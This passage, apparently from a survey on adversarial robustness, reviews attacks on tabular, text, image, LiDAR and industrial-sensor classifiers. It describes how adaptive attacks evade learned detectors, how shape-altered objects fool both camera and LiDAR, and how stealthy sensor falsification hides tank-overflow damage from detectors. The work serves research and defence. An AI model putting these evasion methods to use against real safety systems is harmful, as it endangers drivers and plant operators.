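Attack quality also affects which classifier a designer would choose. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on the four data sets above and a fifth, on Windows malware. Accuracy on unaltered records was a poor guide to robustness. The five networks trained in the ordinary way on phishing addresses scored between 92.5 and 94.4 per cent on unaltered records, but their robust accuracy ranged from 8.9 to 58.0 per cent.

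A designer also could not rank ordinary networks by testing them with attacks that ignore the rules, because robustness against those attacks was unrelated to robustness against attacks that obey them. Simonetto and colleagues add that such tests overstate robustness. This is consistent with the inequality, which implies that an attacker with fewer restrictions should do at least as well, because the benchmark counts every output that breaks a rule as a failed attack. An attack that ignores the rules may produce few valid records, even when many valid records would fool the classifier.

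The malware classifiers had robust accuracies of at least 92 per cent even after ordinary training. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Pierazzi and colleagues, who evaded their Android detectors almost every time by transplanting real code. The two studies used different detectors, but they also limited the attacker differently. The benchmark's malware features include the functions that a program imports. If the classifier records each import as 0 or 1, adding a single import is a change of size 1, twice the benchmark's usual limit of 0.5, which a real malware author does not have to obey.

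### Training against attacks that ignore the rules

Attacks that obey the rules are slow to compute, so a defender might prefer to train against attacks that ignore them. This would protect against every valid change within a norm ball if the classifier learned to resist all changes in the ball, but no classifier does. Much of the training may also go toward records that could never occur.

Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks against PGD, which ignores the rules, and then attacked them with CAA, which obeys them. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, before and after this training:

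| Network | Phishing | Loans | Botnets | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9 → 56.7 | 7.9 → 70.3 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 10.8 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 49.5 → 69.8 | 2.4 → 10.4 | 40.8 → 94.0 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
| STG | 58.0 → 90.0 | 53.6 → 12.1 | 95.3 → 95.1 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 11.0 → 91.8 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

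The effect of adversarial training varied by domain. For phishing, it improved every network, by 20 to 81 percentage points. For loans, it greatly improved two networks, barely helped a third and ruined the other two, with natural accuracy falling from 66.4 to 15.6 per cent for STG and from 67.4 per cent to zero for TabNet. For botnets, three networks had little room to improve, while VIME gained 53 points and TabNet again became useless. For intensive care, the results ranged from a gain of 53 points to a loss of 19. In the benchmark's malware data, where every network was already robust, adversarial training changed the figures by only a few points.

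These accuracies cover only the records that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses. A classifier that labelled every address as phishing would score 100 per cent, with or without an attack. A similar bias may explain part of TabNet's improvement on intensive-care patients, since its accuracy on unaltered records from the attacked class rose from 79.7 to 98.4 per cent. Where accuracy drops to nearly zero, the network may be assigning almost every record to the other class.

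Training against impossible attacks can therefore be worthwhile, but it is not necessarily the best option. Tong and colleagues protected PDF malware detectors better by training them against a simulated attacker that could not change conserved features than against one that could change anything.

Adding artificial records to adversarial training can also help. The benchmark tested six ways of generating them, and in 16 of 20 combinations of network and data set, at least one improved on adversarial training alone. Cutmix, the simplest method, was most often the best. It builds a new record by combining half the features of one genuine record with the remaining features of another from the same class. On phishing addresses, when the attacker's budget rose tenfold to 5, the best TabNet model trained with artificial data kept a robust accuracy above 40 per cent, while TabNet with adversarial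 training alone fell to zero.

### When text has to keep its meaning

An attack on a text classifier usually changes a few words. Two natural rules are that the new text must mean the same as the old one (a relational invariant) and must be fluent (a validity constraint). Both are harder to check than a debt-to-income ratio. A program can compare sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, but two sentences with similar embeddings can still mean different things.

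*Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined automatic measures with human judgement, reports that most attack methods fooled the classifiers, but that their language was often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label. For example, if an attack changes "The plot is hardly dull" to "The plot is hardly lively", the review becomes negative, so a classifier that switches its answer from "positive" to "negative" is correct.

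*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) also concerns what should count as a successful attack on text. Requiring attacks to preserve meaning and grammar lowers their measured success rate by tightening the definition of success, without making the classifier more robust. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's answer on 90 of 100 reviews, but human readers find that 40 of these 90 have changed meaning and another 20 are ungrammatical. Under the stricter definition, the success rate falls from 90 to 30 per cent, although the classifier gives the same answers.

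When a review is rejected because its meaning has changed, the classifier may have been right, so removing that review corrects an overcount of errors. Reviews rejected as ungrammatical are still errors, and they matter for security because someone trying to get abuse past a filter loses little by writing badly. Blocking ungrammatical text would also silence many honest writers.

The remaining 30 per cent may also be too low, because it counts only the attack's outputs that happened to satisfy the rules, as the first PGD experiments did for network records. An attack that searched from the start for fluent replacements with the same meaning might also succeed on some of the other 70 reviews.

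## Can an attacker defeat the check itself?

Some checks are exact. A program can detect any TCP flags in a UDP record, so the attacker can pass only by leaving them out. But to check a speaker's gender or a sign's shape, the defender needs a model that estimates the property from data. The attacker can then break the invariant and still pass if the model estimates the property wrongly.

### One change that meets two conditions

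Let D(x̃) be the check's alarm score, and suppose the system refuses every input that scores above zero. An attacker who wants a wrong label must solve

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and D(x + δ) ≤ 0.

The second condition removes some of the attacker's options, so by the earlier inequality it cannot reduce the size of the smallest successful change. Whether it makes that change much larger depends on how much the two conditions conflict.

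Suppose the attacker can fool the classifier by moving an input 2 units in a direction v, and the classifier's boundary is flat. The alarm score is linear and rises fastest in a direction u, and the input starts exactly at the alarm threshold, so the attacker has no room to spare. If the angle between u and v is φ, the smallest change that meets both conditions has a size of 2/sin φ:

| Angle between the two directions | Smallest change that passes the check and fools the classifier |
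|---|---|
| 90° | 2 |
| 60° | 2.31 |
| 30° | 4 |
| 10° | 11.5 |
| 0° | None |

In the 3072 dimensions of a small colour image, two random directions are usually within two degrees of a right angle. At that angle, the check adds less than 0.1 per cent to the distance an attacker must move the image. A linear check removes at most one of the dimensions the attacker can use, so it is valuable only if nearly every change that fools the classifier also fails the check.

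Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, searched for such changes by treating "refuse" as an extra label, whose score is the highest ordinary label's score multiplied by 1 + D. If the highest ordinary score is 8, "refuse" scores 12 and wins when D is 0.5, but scores 4 and loses when D is −0.5. To succeed, an ordinary attack on this combined classifier, aimed at one of the original labels, must both produce that label and avoid refusal.

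### Detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, each meant to recognise adversarial images. They first ran a strong attack that ignored the detector, then one designed to evade it. The table gives results for five of them, with the average ℓ2 size of the successful changes:

| What the detector examines | Data | Attacks stopped when the attacker ignores the detector | Average change without the detector | Average change that also evades it |
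|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using an extra label for attacks | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The image, using a separate network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Agreement between randomly thinned copies of the network | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| A blurred copy of the image | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | No increase |

The first two detectors stopped nearly all attacks not designed to evade them, but an attacker could evade them with a change only 10 to 13 per cent larger. Keeping the detector secret hardly helped either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the first detector on separate data and attacked the copy. The altered images fooled the real system 98 per cent of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector.

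The fourth detector did best. It switches off random parts of the network and rejects an image if the resulting predictions disagree. On CIFAR-10, it forced attackers to make changes about five times as large, although people still could not see them. The first attempt to evade it failed, and because the detector still caught 60 per cent of the altered images, it looked much safer than it was. Carlini and Wagner then attacked many copies of the network at once, each with different random parts switched off, and succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

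A defender can also mistake a common feature of existing attacks for an invariant. One detector broke images down into principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much of the variation in a data set they account for, and found that altered MNIST digits had unusual weights on the lowest-ranked ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always black in genuine digits but which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. An attacker can keep the borders black with almost no added difficulty. On CIFAR-10, which has no such borders, the difference between altered and genuine images disappeared.

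By 2020, most designers of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had already been tested this way. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the claimed figure. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth did not reply.

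One of the thirteen defences, "The Odds are Odd", adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores for the labels shift too much. The paper reported that this detected 71.4 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to the decision boundary or unusually confident, and that the detector had learned to recognise both. They altered each image so that its scores matched those of a genuine image from another class. This alone cut detection to between 10 and 17 per cent, and also accounting for the added noise when searching for the perturbation cut it to zero.

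Another defence, for speech recognition, relied on something close to a relational invariant. The beginning of a recording should produce the same words whether the system transcribes that part alone or the whole recording. Tramèr and colleagues searched for changes that made both transcriptions agree on the attacker's chosen sentence, and they succeeded every time. Obeying the invariant raised the median ℓ∞ change by only 12 per cent, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 steps.

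### What a sound test must include

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing an adaptive attack only after the defender has specified the whole defence, and revising the attack if the defence changes. It also recommends scoring each input by the best of several attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a system on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap. Testing with either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60 per cent, but an attacker who can try both reduces it to 20 per cent.

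Tests of a defence based on an invariant must include inputs that break the rule but pass the check, and must attack every stage of the system. In a hierarchical classifier, unlike one with a separate check, the attacker can usually succeed by fooling either the root or the leaf. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked the root of their CIFAR-10 hierarchy, and then the leaves wherever the root attack had failed, robust accuracy was the 45.46 per cent reported earlier. When they allowed the attacker to target only one of the classifiers, it was 59.11 per cent, but a real attacker would not have to accept that restriction.

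An attack's objective also has to match the attacker's goal. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that has a separate detector for each label and accepts an input only if it satisfies the detector for the predicted label. The designers' own attack tried to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, which wasted much of its budget. Targeting one wrong label at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30 to 11 per cent, with the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of unperturbed inputs. A second version of the defence fell from 55 to 37 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower these figures much further, because the defence was simple and longer searches lowered accuracy by only another percentage point. A defence can therefore keep some robustness under a good adaptive attack.

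An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed eventually, even if it has to replace the input with a different one, so a failure points to a flaw in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues found such a flaw in the original test of the speech defence, where the unlimited attack sometimes failed.

The number of attempts also matters if the system behaves randomly. Another of the thirteen defences misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10 per cent of the time, depending on its own random choices. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who submits the same unaltered image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label.

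A detection rate is easier to judge alongside the share of genuine inputs refused. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting the share of attacks caught when the system refuses 1 per cent of genuine inputs. The inner-layer detector in the table caught 81 per cent of attacks but also refused 28 per cent of genuine images, which would make it useless in most systems. It also helps to compare a defence with a good ordinary classifier. One defence gave the classifier only the 25 most important components of each digit, which made one kind of network nearly three times as hard to fool. But an undefended convolutional network, the usual kind for images, was both more accurate and harder to fool.

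### When the attacker can reach the second sensor

A second sensor avoids many of these problems if the attacker cannot influence it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used LiDAR to read the shape of road signs and assumed that nobody would actively attack the LiDAR. They also tested whether small changes in the LiDAR data could fool a shape classifier that was about 98 per cent accurate. The attack succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts for the output "triangle", about 90 per cent for "circle" and "inverted triangle", and 32 per cent for "diamond". They estimated that building these changes into a real sign would alter its depth by at most 1.2 to 3.2 centimetres.

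They concluded that such changes might be visible and so fell outside their threat model. But a vandal may not mind if a one-centimetre dent is visible up close, provided that passing drivers ignore it. The experiment altered only data, so it does not show that denting a real sign this way would work. If that did work, the attacker would not need to fool the camera as well, because the system identifies a stop sign from the LiDAR alone.

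Chandrasekaran and colleagues also knew of no earlier work that attacked both sensors together with small changes. Cao, Wang and colleagues soon published such an attack in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), although on obstacles instead of signs. They studied sensor fusion, in which a car combines evidence from several sensors, and listed the 2019 road-sign proposal among the works that treat fusion as a defence. That defence depends on at least one sensor remaining reliable.

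Stickers change an object's colour but not its shape, so they affect only the camera. Cao and colleagues instead altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as traffic cones, which changes both the camera image and the LiDAR reading. The altered cone looked slightly worn or broken, and participants in a user study did not find it suspicious when seen from a driver's position. The sensors measured a different shape, even though a person would say the cone had kept its shape.

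With full knowledge of the driving software, Cao and colleagues made objects that both sensors missed in more than 91 per cent of cases, using three kinds of object and 100 recorded driving scenes for each. They also tested the attack in more realistic conditions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Printed object in front of a car's LiDAR | LiDAR missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale model with real camera and LiDAR | Both missed it at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 positions |
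| Simulated car approaching an altered cone | Collision in all 100 runs |
| Simulated car approaching a normal cone | No collision in 100 runs |

Nobody let the software drive a real car at the object, because of cost and safety. The software used fixed rules to combine the detections from each sensor, so the results may not apply to systems that fuse the data with a neural network.

Cao and colleagues then tried several defences. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 per cent without affecting the detection of normal objects, and retraining the camera's network on altered objects reduced it to 69 per cent. A quick form of adversarial training reduced it only to 95 per cent. The attacks were not adapted to these defences, and earlier work had defeated smoothing with adaptive attacks, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed against smoothing more than 66 per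 cent of the time. Cao and colleagues also suggested adding sensors at different angles, or radar, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too.

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. They report that researchers have described objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. Other attacks spoof the LiDAR by feeding it false signals chosen to be consistent with the camera's view, so a check that compares the two sensors finds no disagreement.

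Only seven of the 48 studies concerned fusion, and only some of those used coordinated attacks on several sensors. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who expose a weakness in one sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

They offer their own example, in which false camera and LiDAR evidence agrees on a pedestrian who isn't there. They inserted the evidence directly into recorded data, so the example shows how fusion software treats consistent false evidence, but not whether an attacker could produce it on a road. An attacker using real equipment would have to deal with weather, camera filters and timing, and only 15 of the 48 studies included any real-world test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' view that active LiDAR attacks are difficult still has some support. It is a reasonable basis for excluding a vandal with stickers, but a weak one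 for excluding a well-equipped attacker.

### Physical laws in industrial plants

In a water plant or factory, physical laws connect the readings of different sensors. For example, the level of a tank must rise by the net inflow divided by the tank's area. A defender can use the flow readings to predict the next level and raise an alarm if the reported level differs too much from the prediction. An attacker who controls the level sensor can still report false values but has to keep them close to the prediction.

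A success rate is a poor measure of such an attack because it doesn't reflect how much damage the attack does. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring the greatest damage an attacker can do without raising an alarm, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less undetected damage at the same rate of false alarms. The measure assumes that the attacker knows the detector and stays just within its limits, so catching clumsy attacks doesn't improve a detector's result.

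Suppose a plant reads a tank's level once a minute, and its predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. The attacker wants the tank to overflow and so reports levels that are too low. Consider two detectors:

- **A stateless detector** judges each reading alone and raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. The attacker can under-report by almost the whole threshold every minute. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so these amounts add up.
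- **A stateful detector** keeps a running total of the errors. Each minute it adds the latest shortfall and subtracts 0.5 millimetres, never letting the total fall below zero, and it raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. A second total does the same for readings that are too high.

If we set the thresholds to give the same rate of false alarms, the real level can exceed the reported one after an hour by approximately these amounts:

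| Average time between false alarms | Stateless detector | Stateful detector |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 14 cm | 3.3 cm |
| One day | 20 cm | 3.6 cm |
| One week | 23 cm | 3.8 cm |

At one false alarm a day, the stateless detector's threshold is 3.4 millimetres, which lets an attacker hide 60 × 3.4 = 204 millimetres in an hour. The stateful detector's limit is about 6.1 millimetres, which allows 6.1 + 60 × 0.5 = 36 millimetres. Both detectors use the same physical law and the same readings, so the whole difference comes from the stateful detector's record of past errors. But a slow attacker can still hide about 72 centimetres from the stateful detector in a day.

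Urbina and colleagues made this kind of comparison between stateless and stateful detectors, measuring the damage in metres and the time between false alarms in minutes. They found that many published detection schemes did not limit the damage from stealthy attacks. But in simulations and in experiments on test plants and real control systems, they could reduce the damage in several cases by combining and configuring detectors properly.

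A physical law constrains the attacker only if some of the readings it connects are genuine. An attacker who controls the flow sensors as well as the level sensor can report a smaller inflow that matches the false level exactly. The prediction error is then no larger than usual, and neither detector raises an alarm, however full the tank gets.

Defenders have responded by looking for evidence that is harder to imitate. The Cyber-Physical Systems Virtual Organization's archive describes a system that learns the characteristic noise of each sensor and of the process it measures. In tests on a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution testbed, it identified many sensors with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It also detected a class of "zero-alarm" attacks, designed to pass statistical detectors. The noise fingerprint is also a learned check, so a full test would include an attacker who imitates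 the noise too.

Nishad and colleagues note that plants often use physical invariants as an independent layer of protection alongside a learned anomaly detector. In their 2025 attack, an attacker who knows both the detector and the invariants searches for a change that satisfies the invariants and fools the detector. This is the same joint problem as before, with a physical law in place of D. An operator who treats the two layers as independent would overestimate their combined protection against such an attacker.

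## Can enforcing an invariant make a classifier weaker?

The attacks discussed so far change a classifier's answer while the right answer stays the same. A classifier can also make the opposite error, keeping its answer when the right answer changes. Enforcing an invariant can cause this error if it makes the classifier ignore a change that alters the right answer. The inequality μ(T ∩ I) ≥ μ(T) does not rule this out, because it holds only for a fixed classifier.

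### Changes that a classifier should not ignore

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) call an altered input an invariance-based adversarial example if the alteration changes its true label but not the classifier's answer. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the usual sense but wrong whenever the true label changes.

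A more realistic case is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 cannot move a fully black or fully white pixel across the cut-off, so the classifier resists most noise. But an attacker can use changes of the same size to draw grey strokes that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. The first step removes these strokes, so the classifier still outputs "1".

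Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed a nearly perfect classifier that makes both kinds of error. Its task is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3. It calculates the point's distance from the centre using all but ten of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point along the outer sphere, putting more of its length into those ten coordinates, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner sphere. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only those ten coordinates. This doesn't change the classifier's answer, which is then wrong. An ordinary robustness test on the inner sphere would find no errors.

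### Digits that people relabelled

To test real classifiers, Jacobsen and colleagues wrote a program that alters MNIST digits until they resemble a different digit. Given an 8, for example, it shifts and rotates the training digits with other labels to find the closest match. If that is a 3, the program changes the 8 to look more like it. The program changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average under ℓ0 and used the whole perturbation budget under ℓ∞.

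Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added a larger ℓ∞ budget and a set of digits that one of the researchers altered by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label:

| Alteration | Digits that people relabelled |
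|---|---|
| Automated, ℓ0 | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Handmade, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Handmade, ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a classifier certified to keep the correct label on at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On digits altered within that limit, it agreed with people on about 60 per cent of those altered automatically (63 per cent in the paper's detailed results) and 12 per cent of the 50 altered by hand. A classifier that always kept the original label would agree with people about as often, since people relabelled 37 per cent of the automatically altered digits and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as right even when people would give the altered digit a different one.

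On the automated digits that people relabelled at 0.4, an undefended network gave the new label 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for Binary-ABS, a classifier designed to resist perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against perturbations of increasing size, and the larger the perturbations a network was trained against, the less often it agreed with people. Even networks trained against perturbations smaller than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

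### Why a norm ball forces a choice

Robustness within a norm ball is an invariance, because it requires the classifier's answer to stay the same under every change up to a certain size. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is 3 units from x, and a shifted copy of x with the same label is 5 units away. A classifier that labels x correctly and never changes its answer within 4 units of x must get the nearer image wrong. If the radius is reduced to 2, the classifier can get that image right, but it can also misclassify the shifted copy. No radius guarantees the right answer for both images, because the one with the different label is closer to x.

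A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could label any image correctly by comparing it with a single example of each class and choosing the class of the nearest one.

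The human study covered only MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image task in 2020 on which classifiers resisted large perturbations. They expect the same trade-off for photographs once classifiers become robust enough. They cite earlier work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, although random noise of that size has no meaning. Some CIFAR-10 defences aim for a limit of 32/255, at which a well-chosen change can turn one class into another, but the usual limit is 8/255.

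Ordinary test data do not expose the problem because they contain few of the digits these classifiers get wrong. They also contain misleading clues that remain under large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even under noise of 0.4, but does not make a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to weaken such clues by also training on slightly rotated and shifted digits. The resulting networks matched human labels more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

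### How ignoring a transformation can shrink the margin

Designers also make classifiers ignore particular transformations, such as rotations, which can reduce robustness to noise. Suppose each input has two features and the classifier must give the same label when their values are swapped. Class A contains the point (4, 0) and class B contains (0, 3). These points are 5 apart, so without the swapping rule, a boundary halfway between them leaves each 2.5 from an error. Under the rule, (3, 0) must also belong to class B, and it is 1 away from (4, 0). The distance to the nearest swapped copy from the other class now limits robustness, so no classifier can keep both (4, 0) and (3, 0) more than 0.5 from the boundary.

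Whether this is a real loss depends on the true labels. If swapping the features never changes the true label, the original classifier was wrong about (3, 0), and its larger margin depended on that mistake. If (3, 0) never occurs, or really belongs to class A, enforcing the invariant has cut the distance by four fifths with no benefit.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) calculated how much robustness a classifier can lose in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*. They used two images, one with a white dot on a grey background and one with a black dot in the same place. With grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1, the images are 2 apart in ℓ2 distance, and a linear classifier can keep each of them 1 away from the boundary. If the label must stay the same wherever the dot appears, the best linear classifier relies only on the sum of the pixel values, which is 1 for a white dot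 and −1 for a black one. An attacker can bring the white dot's sum to zero by darkening each of the d pixels by 1/d, a change with an ℓ2 size of 1/√d. For a 28 by 28 image that is 1/28, or about 0.036, and the dot still looks white.

Shift invariance alone does not explain a loss this large. A white dot and a black dot in different places are √2 apart, so a curved boundary could lie about 0.71 from each image. One such classifier checks whether the brightest pixel differs from grey by more than the darkest pixel does. But training may not produce this classifier. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide shift-invariant network learns the linear boundary, and a real network they trained on the two images was about as easy to fool.

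On MNIST, too, the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. These networks differed only in how much padding they added around the image. A network's prediction stayed the same after a random shift 18 per cent of the time with no padding and 98 per cent of the time with the most padding. Comparisons on photographs showed the same trend, but those networks also differed in other ways.

Shift invariance can also help. Singla and colleagues built artificial data sets with 50 examples in each class and measured the average ℓ2 change needed to fool a network:

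| Data | Ordinary network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors at right angles to one another | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves of different frequencies | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a wave gives a combination of the sine and cosine waves already in its class, so the shifted copies add no new directions to the data. The shifted copies of a random vector, however, spread over the whole input space and can come much closer to the other class.

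### Rotation against noise

Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Invariance vs. Robustness Trade-Off in Neural Networks*, found a similar conflict for rotations. When they trained networks on images randomly rotated through larger and larger angles, the networks' answers became more stable under rotation, but their adversarial robustness fell, especially on MNIST, and the average distance from a test image to the decision boundary shrank. They also found that training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations made the answers less stable under rotation.

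*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives one explanation, using a version of the artificial task with one dependable feature and many weak ones. The features form a grid, and the attacker may shift or rotate the image slightly. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction can move the dependable feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on this feature resists small ℓ∞ noise, but the attacker can hide the feature among the weak ones by shifting the image. Ignoring all 49 positions and using the remaining weak features makes the classifier resist shifts but leaves it vulnerable to small noise.

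Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues prove a related limit for random rotations in *Can we have it all?* (2021). In their task, the dependable feature stays in place and matches the label with probability p. A classifier that correctly labels a share s of rotated inputs can correctly label at most 1 − s(1 − p)/p of attacked inputs. If s is 90 per cent, this limit is 40 per cent when p is 0.6 and 95 per cent when p is 0.95. The theorem therefore implies a serious conflict between accuracy on rotated and attacked inputs only when the dependable feature predicts the label poorly.

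As a partial remedy, they also propose training networks for both kinds of robustness at once, with rotations and noise that gradually become harder. This gave a better balance than training for one kind and then the other, which tended to make networks lose the first while learning the second.

### When the invariance matches the attack

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) tested classifiers against the same transformations they had been trained to ignore. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels in each direction. A classifier counted as correct on a test image only if it labeled it correctly under all 775 combinations of rotation and shift in a grid.

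Their baseline was a form of adversarial training that draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the most damaging one. They then added a penalty, called a regulariser, that grows with the difference between the network's predictions for the original and transformed images. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, attacked |
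|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 9.5 | 95.5 | 18.9 |
| Adversarial | 91.8 | 71.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| Adversarial, with the penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 | 96.1 | 92.7 |

The penalty removed 22 per cent of the remaining errors under attack on CIFAR-10 and 24 per cent on SVHN. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, whose house numbers already appear at various angles.

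Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, a classifier can be robust to such transformations without losing natural accuracy if the transformations never change the true label. Their proof relies on separate clusters like those described earlier, each containing the versions of one image. Norm balls, however, can overlap, so an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 can lie in the balls around both, and a classifier cannot give it both labels.

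These results don't contradict those of Kamath and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues measured robustness to rotations and shifts, not norm-bounded noise. A designer who expects both kinds of attack has to test the classifier against both.

### Allowing a tolerance

The penalty discourages different predictions without forbidding them. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, explains why a designer might prefer such a relaxed invariance. One of his examples is a classifier that detects tumours in images of cells. Hospitals use different stains, and the prediction should not depend on which hospital produced the image. But exactly equal predictions are hard to enforce on a neural network, and may be impossible to check with data from only a few hospitals.

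Robey therefore requires only that the predictions for the original and transformed images differ on average by at most a tolerance γ at each hospital. He shows that this changes the lowest achievable average loss by at most Lγ, where L is an upper bound on how quickly that loss changes with γ. For example, if L is 2 and γ is 0.01, the loss changes by at most 0.02.

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) introduced this approach, which addresses natural variation. An average is a weaker safeguard against an attacker, who can look for the exceptions. If the predictions differ by 1 on one image in a hundred and agree on the rest, the average difference is only 0.01, but an attacker can exploit that one image.

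### What a rule with exceptions costs

Suppose 2 per cent of genuine inputs break a rule and the system refuses them. Even with a perfect classifier and no attack, the system's accuracy cannot exceed 98 per cent. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from network records had a similar rate of exceptions.

Suppose the system receives 10,000 inputs, some of them altered by an attacker. Without the rule, every altered input would fool the classifier, and the rule blocks half of them. If 100 inputs are altered, the rule blocks 50 of them but also blocks 198 genuine inputs. If 1,000 are altered, it blocks 500 of them and 180 genuine inputs. The rule prevents more errors than it causes only if the attacker alters more than about 385 of the 10,000 inputs.

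That calculation treats a wrongful refusal and a successful attack as equally harmful. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the rule prevents more harm than it causes once the attacker alters about 40 inputs. The rule would be less worthwhile against an attacker who benefits from forcing refusals.

### Testing an invariant before enforcing it

An invariant should hold on genuine data, including data the designer did not use to choose it. If none of n randomly chosen genuine inputs breaks the rule, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of exceptions is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 2 per cent takes about 150 inputs. These inputs should come from where the system will operate, because a rule about German road signs may fail in another country.

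The invariant should also be consistent with the true label. A classifier should ignore a change only if people give the same label before and after it, which a designer can check with a study like the one on altered digits. If the classifier uses a property to narrow down the possible labels, the property has to separate those labels reliably. Groups learned from a classifier's mistakes may not do so, and in one comparison they lowered robust accuracy on MNIST.

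Finally, the invariant should exclude the smallest successful attacks. To check this, a designer can attack the classifier without the rule, collect the smallest successful changes for each input, and count the inputs for which at least one of these changes obeys the rule. If most inputs have such a change, enforcing the rule adds little robustness, but the system will still refuse genuine inputs that break it.
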